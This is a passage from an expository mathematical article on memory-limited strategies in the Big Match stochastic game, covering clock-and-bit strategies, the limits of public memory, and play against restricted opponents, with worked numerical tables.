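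We value the position at the end of the epoch at 1 if he has won, 0 if he is still playing, and ε − 1 if he has lost. Here ε − 1 is −0.8, slightly better than the −1 per stage he actually gets after losing. When she plays 0, 1, 0, 1, his expected value is 0.1638 − 0.8 · 0.2048 = 0, the same as before the epoch.

| Her choices | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | He wins | He loses | Expected value |
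| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.302 | −0.24 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0 |

Each round's column gives the probability that he plays A in that round. Four 0s lower his expected value by 0.24, not counting the point he collects for each 0 she chooses while he is playing C. Four 1s lose him a point in each round but raise his expected value by 0.59.

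### Why the order of her choices doesn't matter

If she chooses 1, 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 0, 0, his expected value is again exactly 0. In fact it depends only on how many 0s and 1s the epoch contains. Let α be the lead of her 1s over her 0s at the end of the epoch, divided by s. It runs from −1 for all 0s to 1 for all 1s, and his average payoff from playing C throughout the epoch would be −α. The expected value at the end of the epoch is

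p^((1−α)s) − p^s.

The proof tracks the lead of the 1s, which goes up by one when she chooses 1, a round in which A would win, and down by one when she chooses 0, a round in which A would lose. If the lead rises from c to c + 1 in one round and falls from c + 1 to c in another, the two rounds together add zero to his expected value. He plays A in the first with probability ε · p^(s−1−c). The lead is one higher before the second, so the probability is larger by a factor of 1/p. A loss has the value ε − 1 = −p, and the factor p cancels the factor 1/p.

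In the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, the lead goes from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and 0. Rounds 2 and 3 form one pair, with a win probability of 0.128 and a loss probability of 0.16. Rounds 1 and 4 form the other, with a win probability of 0.1024 and a loss probability of 0.128. In each pair, the win probability is 0.8 times the loss probability.

This is why he values a loss at ε − 1. With −1, each pair would add a small error, and an infinite game has infinitely many pairs. With ε − 1, the total error is at most ε, because he can lose only once.

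Pairing leaves one round for each level that the lead crosses on its way from 0 to its final value. If the 1s finish ahead by αs, these rounds are αs rises, and their win probabilities are ε · p^(s−1), ε · p^(s−2) and so on, which add up to p^((1−α)s) − p^s. If the 0s finish ahead, the unpaired rounds are falls, and the same formula gives a negative number. Hansen and colleagues note that their proof broadly resembles that of a lemma in Kohlberg's 1974 paper on absorbing games. The 2016 sampling strategy also matches upward and downward crossings, but there the pairs cancel only approximately.

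The exponent (1 − α)s is twice the number of 0s in the epoch, so the first term of the formula is the probability that he would sample none of her 0s if the epoch ran to its end. The second term is the probability that the epoch has no candidate. Since the first term is positive, none of her sequences can lower his expected value by more than p^s in one epoch.

### Joining the epochs

An endless game has infinitely many epochs, so the possible losses of p^s must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Longer epochs make them smaller. Hansen and colleagues give epoch i as many rounds as possible without p^(−s) exceeding i^(1+ε), so its length grows like log i. The player can then lose at most 2/i^(1+ε) in epoch i, and these bounds have a finite sum. He plays C for a single stage in each of the first epochs and begins testing only when all the losses still to come add up to less than ε. His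 expected value therefore never falls below −ε.

As in the Mertens–Neyman strategy, protecting his value is not enough. He also has to punish her for keeping his payoffs low. Call an epoch bad if he is still playing C when it begins and her 1s lead by a share of at least ε, so that he would average −ε or less in it. In a bad epoch the first term of the formula is at least p^((1−ε)s), and with the chosen length this is at least

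1/i^((1−ε)(1+ε)) = 1/i^(1−ε²).

With ε = 0.2, the possible losses are of order 1/i^1.2 and the gains from bad epochs are at least 1/i^0.96, so the losses have a finite sum and the gains do not. The strategy works because one choice of length puts the exponent for the losses slightly above 1 and the exponent for the gains slightly below 1.

His value always lies between −1 and 1, so the expected total of the gains from bad epochs, each counted as 1/i^(1−ε²), is at most 2. If bad epochs made up a lasting share of the game while he was still playing, their gains would add up to infinity. So either he stops, or the share of stages in bad epochs tends to zero.

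His payoffs then follow his value closely in almost every epoch:

- After a win he gets 1 per stage, which is exactly his value.
- After a loss he gets −1 per stage, which is ε below his value.
- In an epoch that he plays to its end without stopping, and that is not bad, he averages more than −ε, while his value is 0.
- The epoch in which he stops can go badly, but there is only one of these.

The bad epochs take up a negligible share of a long game, and his expected value is at least −ε, so his expected average cannot be much lower than that. Hansen and colleagues show that it is at least −5ε in every long enough game, and that the expected liminf average is at least −4ε. On the scale from 0 to 1 these guarantees are 1/2 − 2.5ε and 1/2 − 2ε, and he can bring them as close to 1/2 as he likes by choosing a small ε.

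A game may end in the middle of an epoch, or Player 2 may put all her 1s at the start of one. Neither matters in the long run, because the current epoch becomes a tiny fraction of the rounds played so far. The n-th epoch has on the order of log n rounds, while the first n epochs together have on the order of n log n. In the 2016 strategy, by contrast, each epoch lasts about as long as all earlier ones together, so Player 1 has to divide it into sub-epochs and keep count of them.

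### Why the length must grow like a logarithm

If all epochs had the same length, Player 1 could count the rounds with finitely many memory states and would need no clock. His strategy would then be a finite automaton, and finite automata guarantee only 0. If Player 2 always chose 0, Player 1 would have the same small chance of playing A against a 0 in every epoch, so he would eventually do it.

Let the length of epoch i be a · ln i/ln(1/p) for some constant a. He can lose about 1/i^a in epoch i, and he gains about 1/i^(a(1−α)) if her 1s lead by a share α. The losses have a finite sum only if a is greater than 1. The gains have an infinite sum only if a(1 − α) is at most 1, which means α is at least 1 − 1/a, so he tolerates any smaller lead forever.

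Suppose he used epochs with a = 2. Player 2 could choose 0 until some late epoch, then make her 1s outnumber her 0s by just under 1/2 of the length of every epoch after that, spreading the 1s evenly. If he has not already lost, he will probably never play A, and his average will be about −1/2, or 1/4 on the scale from 0 to 1. If epoch length grew faster than any multiple of log i, she could make this lead as close to 1 as she liked, and his strategy would be worthless. Hansen and colleagues choose a = 1 + ε, which limits the lead he tolerates to ε/(1 + ε).

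The epochs are therefore short and hardly grow. With ε = 0.2, in the proof he plays C for about 312 million stages and then starts testing with epochs of 105 rounds. Epoch one trillion has 148 rounds. He could skip the wait and start with epochs of 105 rounds at stage 1, since the argument works as long as the sum of the later losses is small.

How strongly he reacts in an epoch of 105 rounds depends on how many 0s he might sample. The table shows his average, on the scale from 0 to 1, against three opponents who place their 0s at the start of each epoch.

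| Share of 1s in each epoch | His average while he plays C | Chance that he stops in one epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | Almost 1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 60% | 0.4 | About 1 in 140 million |

The strategy beats an opponent who always chooses 1 almost at once, much faster than the sampling strategy of 2016 does, but it is slow against an opponent who chooses 1 only slightly more often than the other action.

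To get 0.45 in long finite games from the bound of 1/2 − 2.5ε, the player has to set ε = 0.02. The remaining losses then add up to less than ε only from about epoch 10¹⁸⁵ on, where each epoch has about 21,500 rounds. Even if he starts at that epoch, its first round is the candidate with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁹⁰. The Blackwell–Ferguson player with the same long-run guarantee starts with a probability of 1/100.

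### What the hidden bit replaces

In a 2018 discussion paper, Hansen and colleagues also described the strategy without a hidden state, using the formula above for the probability of A. The formula shows that his play depends only on the clock and her choices since the current epoch began. If he could look back at those choices, he could calculate the probability at each stage and would not need the bit. In an epoch of 105 rounds, the bit replaces a record of up to 104 choices.

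A recall strategy looks back only a certain number of stages. If that number is fixed, the strategy is worthless in the Big Match, because Player 1 updates such a record deterministically. Hansen and colleagues note that looking back a multiple of log t stages at stage t is enough, since no epoch is longer than that, but they leave open how little recall would be enough. They compare this with Levy's work on delayed information, which shows that Player 1 can guarantee nearly the full value without seeing Player 2's latest t/(log t)^β choices at stage t, for any β above 1, as long as he sees the earlier ones.

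He has to hide only what the bit means. Before the game, he can secretly toss a coin for each stage to decide whether a 0 or a 1 will stand for "possible" at that stage. He can then show her the bit, because each symbol is equally likely at every stage whatever his true state is, so she learns nothing from it. Hansen and colleagues use this to show that every strategy with k private memory states is equivalent to a secret choice among uncountably many strategies with k public states. None of those public strategies guarantees anything in the Big Match by itself. The infinite list of coin tosses replaces the hidden memory, though the definition does not count it as memory.

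### From the Big Match to other games

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021), in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory*, extended the result to every two-player zero-sum absorbing game. For every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal strategy that uses the clock and three memory states, which take two bits to store. The theorem also covers games in which the players choose from infinite but compact sets of actions, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. The best earlier result for absorbing games with finitely many actions was the 2016 strategy, whose memory grows.

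It is still unknown whether a fixed number of private memory states is enough in every finite stochastic game. This question motivated the 2018 paper, which calls it the main open problem. Hansen and colleagues listed it as open again in 2025, and no published proof or counterexample appears to have settled it by December 2026.

The Big Match proof does not extend directly to general stochastic games, because it twice uses the fact that the state changes at most once. Player 1 can overvalue a lost position by ε because he loses only once, and he can ignore what he earns in the epoch in which he stops because there is only one such epoch. In a general stochastic game, play can move between states infinitely often, so errors like these could add up without limit. A proof would have to control them with a fixed number of memory states, and a counterexample would have to work against every strategy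 with a clock and finitely many hidden states, including those that update their memory at random.

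## 2025: any fixed number of publicly visible memory states guarantees nothing

The clock-and-bit strategy guarantees Player 1 nearly 1/2 only if Player 2 doesn't know the bit. If she can see it, she can bring his long-run average payoff down to 0 by choosing 0 while he might still stop and 1 once he has ruled out stopping.

### Playing against a visible bit

He can play A only in the state "possible", and each 0 she chooses there moves him to "off" with probability 1 − p², where p = 1 − ε. Under her reply, he can play A only in rounds where she chooses 0, so he can never score 1*. He earns a point in each round until his state changes, and then nothing for the rest of the epoch.

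An event with probability 1 − p² in each round takes 1/(1 − p²) rounds to happen on average, and that is the most he can expect to earn in an epoch, however long the epoch is. With ε = 0.2, it is 2.8 points. If he begins with epochs of 105 rounds, his average is about 0.026 at first and about 0.019 by epoch one trillion, which has 148 rounds. The first n epochs give him at most about 2.8n points over a number of rounds that grows like n log n, so his average tends to 0. A smaller ε doesn't help. With ε = 0.02, he earns about 25 points in an epoch of 21,500 rounds.

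An opponent who cannot see the bit does much worse with almost the same choices. Suppose she chooses 0 three times at the start of each 105-round epoch and 1 for the other 102 rounds. With probability 0.8⁶, or 0.26, he samples none of the three 0s, and he then almost certainly plays A against a 1, so he probably scores 1* within a few epochs. The opponent who sees the bit also chooses about three 0s per epoch on average, but she waits until he is harmless before she chooses 1. He plays A in one of these epochs with a probability of about 1 in 12 billion, and always against a 0.

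If he kept every epoch at 105 rounds, she would have to give him about 2.8 points in each, but strategies with epochs of equal length lose to an opponent who always chooses 0.

### The theorem

In 2025, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved that a fixed number of public memory states guarantees Player 1 nothing, even with a clock and random updating. For any such strategy and any δ > 0, Player 2 has a reply that holds Player 1's expected average to at most δ in every sufficiently long game. The 2016 theorem about deterministic updating is a special case. Hansen and colleagues had already remarked, in their paper on the clock and the bit, that the proof of the 2016 theorem could be generalised to all public memory.

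What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on his strategy, because he can guarantee 1/2 with a single memory state if he knows the game's length. By the theorem, each strategy fails once the game is long enough, so none works for all long games.

To reply, she needs only the stage number, his current memory state and one random draw made before the game.

### The proof

Let a(t, m) be the probability that he plays A at stage t if he is still playing and his memory state is m. She knows his strategy, so she knows all these numbers.

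She follows a plan that marks some pairs (t, m) of a stage and a memory state, and she chooses 1 in marked pairs and 0 in all others. The values a(t, m) of the marked pairs must add up to less than δ/3. He can score 1* only by playing A in a marked pair, so under any such plan he scores 1* with probability less than δ/3.

Plan 1 marks nothing, so she always chooses 0. She builds each later plan from the one before it by marking more pairs.

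For any plan within the budget, let P(t, m) be the probability that he is still playing at stage t with memory state m. He can get a point at stage t only if he has scored 1*, which has probability less than δ/3, or if he plays C in an unmarked pair. Call the stage bad for her if his expected payoff there is at least δ. At a bad stage, he is in an unmarked pair with probability more than 2δ/3. There are at most M unmarked pairs at that stage, so at least one of them has a probability P(t, m) of at least 2δ/(3M). She picks one such pair for each bad stage.

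The picked pairs turn out to carry little risk for her if she ignores the early ones. Under the current plan she chooses 0 in them, so if he plays A in one of them, he gets 0*. He can do that only once, so the probabilities of its happening in the various picked pairs add up to at most 1:

sum of P(t, m) · a(t, m) over the picked pairs ≤ 1.

Each P(t, m) in this sum is at least 2δ/(3M). Therefore

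sum of a(t, m) over the picked pairs ≤ 3M/(2δ).

With M = 2 and δ = 0.3, for example, the sum is at most 10, which may be far above her budget of 0.1. But because the sum is finite, the part beyond stage n becomes as small as she likes when n is large. She finds a stage after which the picked pairs use less than what is left of the budget, and marks the picked pairs from that stage on. This gives her the next plan, which is again within the budget.

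The budget counts a(t, m) in full, although he may rarely be in state m at stage t. She cannot use the smaller number P(t, m) · a(t, m), because marking more pairs changes her choices, and her choices affect his memory. A state he rarely reaches under one plan may be common under the next. The lower limit on P(t, m) solves this problem by turning a bound that holds under one plan into a bound that holds under all plans.

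She repeats the step as often as she likes. Whenever a plan gives him δ or more at a late stage, the next plan marks one more memory state at that stage. Marked pairs of stage and memory state stay marked, and each stage has only M states to mark. So at any late stage, at most M of the plans give him δ or more.

Finally, she secretly draws one of K plans, each with probability 1/K, and follows it for the whole game. At a late stage, at most M of the K plans pay him up to 1, and the others pay him less than δ. His expected payoff there is therefore at most

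M/K + δ.

With M = 2, δ = 0.05 and K = 40, this is 0.1. The early stages matter less and less as the game gets longer, so his average in long games is at most slightly above 0.1. She can hold his average as close to 0 as she wants by using a smaller δ and more plans.

She draws a plan at random because the stages that go badly for her can lie in different parts of the game under different plans. If these parts grow quickly enough, each single plan might give him a high average at some lengths. When only the liminf average counts, she doesn't need the draw. At every late length, at least one of the K plans holds him to a low average, so some plan does so at infinitely many lengths, and she can work out which one.

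The theorem does not settle how much public memory is needed for the limsup average, and Hansen and his co-authors list that question as an open problem.

### The same proof with one memory state

With M = 1, she has nothing to see, and the proof turns into the reply to Markov strategies from the section on Gillette.

Under plan 1 she always chooses 0, and his expected payoff at stage t is the probability that he is still playing after it. This probability never increases, so if it drops below δ, it stays there, and plan 1 is enough for her. Otherwise his expected payoff is at least δ at every stage, and plan 2 marks all stages from some point on. Under plan 2 she chooses 0 before that point and 1 from then on.

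In the example where he plays A with probability 1/(t + 1)² at stage t, suppose δ is 0.03, so that her budget is 0.01. The probabilities from stage 99 onwards add up to 0.01005, just over her budget, and those from stage 100 onwards add up to 0.00995, just under it. So under plan 2 she chooses 0 for the first 99 stages and 1 from then on, as did the opponent who held him to 0.005 earlier.

### The plans against the clock and the bit

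The plans look different when he has two states. For example, in a late epoch of the clock-and-bit strategy with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, he is very unlikely to play A in the first few dozen rounds.

Under plan 1 he earns a point in every round, so every round is expensive. In round 1 his state is always "possible". From round 2 on it is "off" with probability at least 0.36, and he never plays A in that state. Plan 2 can therefore mark "off" in all later rounds without using any of the budget. It also marks "possible" in round 1. In late epochs he plays A in that round with such small probability that the sum over all those epochs is within the budget.

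Under plan 2, she now chooses 1 in round 1, then 0 until he switches to "off", then 1 again. This is the simple reply to the visible bit, delayed by one round. His expected payoff is 1 in round 2, 0.64 in round 3, 0.41 in round 4, and below 0.3 after that. Plan 3 marks "possible" in these three rounds as well, and each later plan adds three more. The table gives his expected payoffs, ignoring the tiny chance that he has stopped.

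| Round of the epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Plan 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No column has more than two entries of 0.3 or above, as the proof requires for M = 2. If she draws one of the first 20 plans at random, his expected payoff in any round of a late epoch is at most about 0.12. Against this strategy she could instead follow plan 2 throughout, since the few rounds in which it gives him a high payoff make up a shrinking share of each epoch as the epochs grow longer. The random draw also keeps his expected payoff low in each round.

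If he hides the bit, she has to mark both states at a stage or neither, and marking both uses too much of the budget near the end of an epoch. In the last of 105 rounds, he is almost certain to play A if his state is still "possible", so marking that round uses nearly 1 of the budget in every epoch. She would like to choose 1 only in the "off" state, where it uses none of the budget, but she doesn't know when he is in it.

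### Secretly relabelling the states

The theorem is consistent with the trick from the previous section, in which he shows her the bit but keeps its meaning secret. That trick turns the clock-and-bit strategy into a random mixture of strategies with two public states. The mixture guarantees nearly 1/2, although by the theorem each strategy in it guarantees only 0.

Hansen and colleagues describe the trick for any number k of private states. For each stage he independently draws a permutation of the states, with all k! equally likely, and shows her his memory state under its new name. With two states, each permutation amounts to a coin toss, and cryptographers call such a secret list of tosses a one-time pad.

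For any particular list of tosses, he has a strategy with two public states. If she knows the list, she can translate his symbols back into the bit and play against it, so his average tends to 0. But her reply is different for each list, and she doesn't know which one he drew. If she prepares for one list, she misreads half of his symbols on average.

A mixture of strategies can guarantee more than any of its parts, so there is no contradiction here. In the one-stage Big Match, for example, C and A each guarantee 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 1/2. The theorem assumes that the opponent knows the player's strategy, apart from the fresh random draws that decide his next action and next memory state, so it does not cover a secret choice of strategy before the game.

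This secret choice has to be very large. There are 2ⁿ lists of tosses for the first n stages, and uncountably many for an endless game. If he draws only L tosses and reuses them over and over, she can learn them all in one late epoch by choosing 1 in its first L rounds. When the epoch is much longer than L, he is very unlikely to play A in those rounds. His state stays "possible" while she chooses 1, so each symbol he shows reveals the toss behind it. Once she knows all L tosses, she can read his bit for the rest of the game. With an endless list of fresh tosses, she can still uncover tosses this way, but they never come up again.

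Relabelling doesn't reduce his secret storage either. He could draw the tosses as he goes instead of keeping the whole list, but then he has to remember the current toss, which is a hidden bit, until the next stage. The difference between private and public memory is therefore meaningful only if he doesn't also choose his strategy in secret.

### A goal for which one public bit is enough

Public memory is not always this weak. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) shows that a clock and one public bit are enough for near-optimal play in simultaneous-move games where a player wants to visit certain target states infinitely often (a Büchi objective).

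The Big Match becomes a game of this kind if Player 1 wins by scoring infinitely many points, whatever his average. He divides the game into blocks. In block i he plays A with probability 0.1/2ⁱ in each round until Player 2 first chooses 0, and then plays C until the block ends. He makes each block long enough that, if she chose only 1s, he would play A at some point with probability at least 1/2. That takes 14 rounds for the first block and 28 for the second. His bit records whether she has chosen a 0 in the current block, so it updates deterministically and she always knows it.

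In each block, only the first 0 can meet an A, so he loses in block i with probability at most 0.1/2ⁱ, and in the whole game with probability at most 0.1. Suppose he never loses. If she fills infinitely many blocks with only 1s, he is certain to play A against a 1 eventually. Otherwise, from some point on, she chooses at least one 0 in every block, and he gets a point for each 0. Either way he scores infinitely many points, so he wins with probability at least 0.9. By replacing 0.1 with a smaller number, he can bring this probability as close to 1 as he likes.

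The same strategy guarantees him nothing when the payoff is the long-run average. She can choose 0 in the first round of each block and 1 in every other round. He then gets one point per block, and because the blocks keep doubling in length, his average falls toward 0. A single visible bit can record whether he has scored in the current block, but to guarantee a positive average he also needs to know roughly how many points he has scored.

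### Public memory that grows

The proof fails in two places if the number of memory states grows with time. The lower limit 2δ/(3M) on the probability of a picked pair then shrinks from stage to stage, so the sum of the a(t, m) may be infinite. The number of plans she needs for her random draw is also proportional to M, so it has no upper limit.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved in 2025 that slowly growing memory is enough. In every finite stochastic game, a player can get within ε of the value in all sufficiently long games with public memory that, with high probability, uses a number of states proportional to log n in the first n stages. He doesn't need a clock, but with one he can make the bound on states always hold.

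Their strategy is a version of the Mertens–Neyman strategy in which the counter s can take only the values M, γM, γ²M and so on, where M is again the floor of the counter and γ is slightly larger than 1. The player stores only the exponent. When the Mertens–Neyman strategy would raise s by a small amount d, he instead raises it to γs with probability d/(s(γ − 1)) and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average change is still d. He moves down in the same way. The method resembles approximate counting, which Robert Morris described in 1978 as a way to count large numbers in small registers, though Morris's counter only goes up.

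In the Big Match with ε = 0.1 and a floor of 100, γ would be 1 + ε/9, or about 1.011. When she chooses 0, he wants to raise s by 0.55 on average, so he moves up one step with probability 0.495 at s = 100 and about 1 in 20,000 at s = 1,000,000. If he plays A with the same probabilities as in the earlier Mertens–Neyman example, his expected prospect still rises slightly at every stage, whichever action she chooses. At s = 100, it rises from 0.49 to about 0.490005.

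If she chooses 0 for a million stages, he uses about 780 states, whereas the exact counter could take up to about 11 million values. Each further thousandfold increase in the length of the game adds about 625 states. Chance may push the counter higher, but the general bound for this γ is about 5,000 states in the first million stages, and he exceeds it with probability at most one in a trillion.

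The guarantee on his expected average in long finite games holds even though she can see the counter at every stage, but it fails for the liminf average. Suppose she has mostly chosen 0, so that s is about half the number of stages played. She now switches to 1 and keeps choosing it until the counter moves down, then goes back to 0. The counter usually moves after about s/41 stages, long before his average has dropped much. But there is always a tiny chance that it will stay put until the game is ten times as long, and this chance is about the same at s = 10⁶ as at s = 10¹². In an endless game she can try again at ever larger scales, so she succeeds infinitely often unless he plays A first, which is unlikely because he rarely plays A when s is large. Each success takes his running average down to about 0.1.

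His liminf average is therefore low, although his expected average at any given late stage stays high. Hansen and colleagues leave open whether some other strategy with on the order of log n public states could do well by both measures.

It is also unknown whether log n is the smallest number of public states that suffices, even in the Big Match. The theorem about fixed memory rules out only a bounded number of states, so a number that grows without limit but more slowly than log n, such as log log n, might still be enough.

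## What changes when the opponent is limited or the score is part of the state

So far Player 2 could use any strategy, and Player 1 had to keep track of the past himself. Player 1 can guarantee more than 1/2 against a restricted opponent, or the same amount with less memory. He also needs less memory if the state of the game includes the score. These are different games, so the value of the original Big Match is still 1/2.

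### An opponent who is a finite automaton

In *Beating a Finite Automaton in the Big Match*, Fortnow and Kimmel (1998) studied the game when Player 2 has to play by a finite automaton. Their results require the automaton to be deterministic, since an automaton that could toss coins would need only one state to hold Player 1 to 1/2.

Until he plays A, she sees only C, so her automaton follows a fixed path. If it has n states, it returns to an earlier state after at most n stages and then repeats a cycle. Her choices are therefore an opening followed by a repeating pattern, with a combined length of at most n.

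A player who knew this sequence in advance could score the maximum of 1 against any such automaton. If the sequence contains a 1, he plays A at that stage, and if it contains only 0s, he plays C forever. The difficulty is finding out what she will do before he commits himself.

If he knows n, he can achieve the maximum with a deterministic method that runs in polynomial time. For example, he can play C for 2n stages, then find an opening followed by a repeating pattern, with combined length at most n, that reproduces her choices so far. Any two sequences of this form that agree for 2n stages agree forever, so the one he finds also predicts her later choices. He then plays A at the next stage where she will choose 1, or C forever if there is no such stage.

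Suppose her automaton has three states and she chooses 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, alternating after the first stage. After four stages her choices also fit the pattern 0, 0, 1 repeated, but that pattern has 0 at stage 5, where she chooses 1. After six stages he knows that she will choose 1 at stage 7, so he plays A there and scores 1*.

If he doesn't know n, a deterministic strategy guarantees only the minimum. If he never plays A while she keeps choosing 1, a one-state automaton that always chooses 1 gives him 0. If he first plays A against that automaton at stage t, an automaton with t states can choose 1 until then and 0 at stage t, which gives him 0*. A player who knows n avoids this by waiting until she has no unused states left for an unexpected switch to 0.

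By choosing randomly, he can get as close to 1 as he likes, even without knowing n. At each stage he can use the shortest description that fits her choices so far, taking the one with the shorter pattern if two descriptions are equally short. If it predicts a 0, he plays C. If it predicts a 1, he plays A with a small probability, which starts at ε/2 and halves each time he discards a description. He loses only if he plays A on a wrong prediction. He discards each description after its first wrong prediction, so his total risk of losing is at most ε/2 + ε/4 + … = ε.

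Only finitely many descriptions come before the true one, so he eventually settles on a correct prediction and his probability of playing A stops shrinking. If she keeps choosing 1 from time to time, he is certain to play A against a 1 at some point. If she stops choosing 1, C earns him a point at every stage from then on.

Against the three-state automaton with ε = 0.04, he starts with the description "always 0" and gives it up after stage 3. He moves to "0, 0, then always 1" and plays A at stage 4 with probability 0.01, losing if he does. Otherwise, he then has the right description and plays A with probability 0.005 at stages 5, 7, 9 and so on, which takes 200 attempts on average. His expected long-run average is 0.99.

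Player 1 can't guarantee exactly 1 against an automaton, for the same reason he can't guarantee exactly 1/2 against an unrestricted opponent. The automaton can choose 1 until the first stage at which he might play A, and 0 at that stage.

The irrevocable move causes this difficulty. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, found that ordinary repeated Matching Pennies has a polynomial-time strategy that does as well as possible against every finite automaton. A wrong guess in that game loses a single point, which disappears in the long-run average.

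### An opponent who repeats one mixed action

Grand-Clément and Vieille let Player 2 randomise but require her to use the same mixed action at every stage. They are motivated by robust Markov decision processes, in which a single decision maker doesn't know exactly how likely each action is to change the state. He wants a plan that works in the worst case, but nature fixes the unknown probabilities once and does not react to his actions.

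They look for Blackwell ε-optimal strategies. They call a strategy Blackwell ε-optimal if there is a rate λ₀ such that, at every discount rate below λ₀ (that is, for every sufficiently patient player), it comes within ε of the discounted value against every stationary opponent.

Against a stationary opponent, he can guarantee 1/2 in the Big Match with a single coin toss. He plays A at stage 1 on heads and C forever on tails. If she chooses 1 with probability y at every stage, his expected payoff per stage is y after heads and 1 − y after tails, so he expects 1/2 overall at every stage, whatever the discount rate. He can't guarantee more, because she can choose 0 and 1 with equal probability at every stage. Against an unrestricted opponent, this strategy guarantees nothing in the long run, because she can choose 0 at stage 1 and 1 from then on.

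Grand-Clément and Vieille then give her a third action, which one can think of as a pass. When she uses it, he gets 1/2 and the game continues even if he plays A.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **A** | 0* | 1* | 1/2 |

The value is still 1/2, because giving her an extra action can't help him, and his optimal strategy for each discount rate still earns 1/2 when she passes.

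The single coin toss no longer guarantees 1/2. Suppose she passes half the time and otherwise chooses 1. He averages 1/4 while he plays C. If the coin makes him play A at stage 1, he scores 1* with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues with C, for an average of 0.625. His overall average is (0.25 + 0.625)/2 = 0.4375.

He has to be prepared to try A more than once. Let N be the number of times he would play A if she always passed, and suppose his plan ignores what she does. If she passes with probability q, the probability that none of his As takes effect is the expected value of q^N, written G(q) here. Two opponents who pass with this probability then determine what G must be:

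- One chooses 0 whenever she doesn't pass. He averages 1 − q/2 if no A takes effect and 0 otherwise, so his score is (1 − q/2) · G(q).
- The other chooses 1 whenever she doesn't pass. He averages q/2 if no A takes effect and 1 otherwise, so his score is 1 − (1 − q/2) · G(q).

The two scores add up to 1, so he can guarantee 1/2 only if both equal 1/2, which means G(q) = 1/(2 − q) for every q. This holds if N is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. He can produce this distribution by tossing a fair coin at every stage, playing A until the first tails and C from then on.

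This strategy has two memory states, "still tossing" and "finished". It doesn't matter whether she can see which state he is in, because a stationary opponent cannot react to it.

A Markov strategy can't imitate the coin-tossing strategy. To do well against both "always 0" and "always 1", the player needs about a 1/2 chance of never playing A. If he decides independently at each stage, this means his probabilities of playing A add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. He therefore plays A at most 0.69 times on average, compared with once for the coin-tossing strategy, which is too rarely against an opponent who usually passes and otherwise chooses 1.

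Grand-Clément and Vieille proved that every Markov strategy falls short of 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. Their proof uses the fact that a sum of many rare independent events is close to a Poisson distribution. The best Markov guarantee is about 0.48, according to the formulas above. The coin-tossing player does better because his As come in a row. After playing A, he plays it again with probability 1/2, which requires him to remember his own last action but none of hers.

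They extended the positive result to all absorbing games in which play can end if and only if he picks from a certain set of his actions and she picks from a certain set of hers. In each of these games, he can come within ε of the value by repeating one mixed action for a random time and then another forever.

The result doesn't extend to all absorbing games. Suppose she also has a third action that ends the game with a payoff of 1/2 forever, whatever he plays. The value is still 1/2, but no strategy that ignores her choices guarantees more than 1/3 against stationary opponents.

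- If h is at least 2/3, she always chooses 0, and he gets at most 1/3.
- If h is at most 1/3, she always chooses 1, and he gets at most 1/3.
- If h lies in between, she chooses 0 at nearly every stage and ends the game with a tiny probability each time. With probability close to h he plays A first and gets 0*. Otherwise he gets 1/2, so his average is at most about (2/3) · (1/2), or 1/3.

In such a game he has to watch what she does, even though she never changes her behaviour.

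### A game that displays the score

A player using the 1968 running-score strategy needs more and more memory only because he has to store the score. In the Big Match on the integers, a game from the 1990s, the state contains the score. The state is an integer called the position. When he plays C, the position goes down by one if his opponent chooses 0 and up by one if she chooses 1, so it equals the starting position minus the running score. There are no points. He wins if he plays A against a 1 or if the position falls below every level, and otherwise he loses. The value, which is the probability of winning that he can guarantee, is 1/2 from every position.

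Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, describe a near-optimal strategy for this game. Starting from position x, the player picks a number N and plays A with probability 1/(n + 1)² at position x + N − n. He then wins with probability at least N/(2N + 2). This is the 1968 square rule with M = N, but here it needs no memory.

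They also list a fair coin as her optimal strategy, which is right only if he has to make the position tend to minus infinity. Under the condition they state, he only needs the position to fall below every level. If he always plays C against a fair coin, that happens with probability 1, so he wins. The value is 1/2 under either condition, but under theirs she has to choose 1 slightly more often than 0.

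The Big Match on the natural numbers is simpler to score, since he wins as soon as the position reaches 0 or he plays A against a 1. He loses if he plays A against a 0 or if neither player's choices ever settle the game. From position x the value is

(x + 2)/(2x + 2),

which is 3/4 at position 1, 2/3 at position 2 and 0.505 at position 99. She can hold him to it by choosing 1 with exactly this probability at each position x. If he plays A, he wins with that probability at once, and if he plays C, the expected value of the next position is the same number.

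### One rule for every starting position

The square rule depends on where the game starts. It sets a ceiling at x + N, where he is certain to play A. The rule works well from any position far below the ceiling, but it fails from the ceiling because she chooses 0 there and he loses at once. He can raise the ceiling so that the rule works from more starting positions, but no finite ceiling works for all of them.

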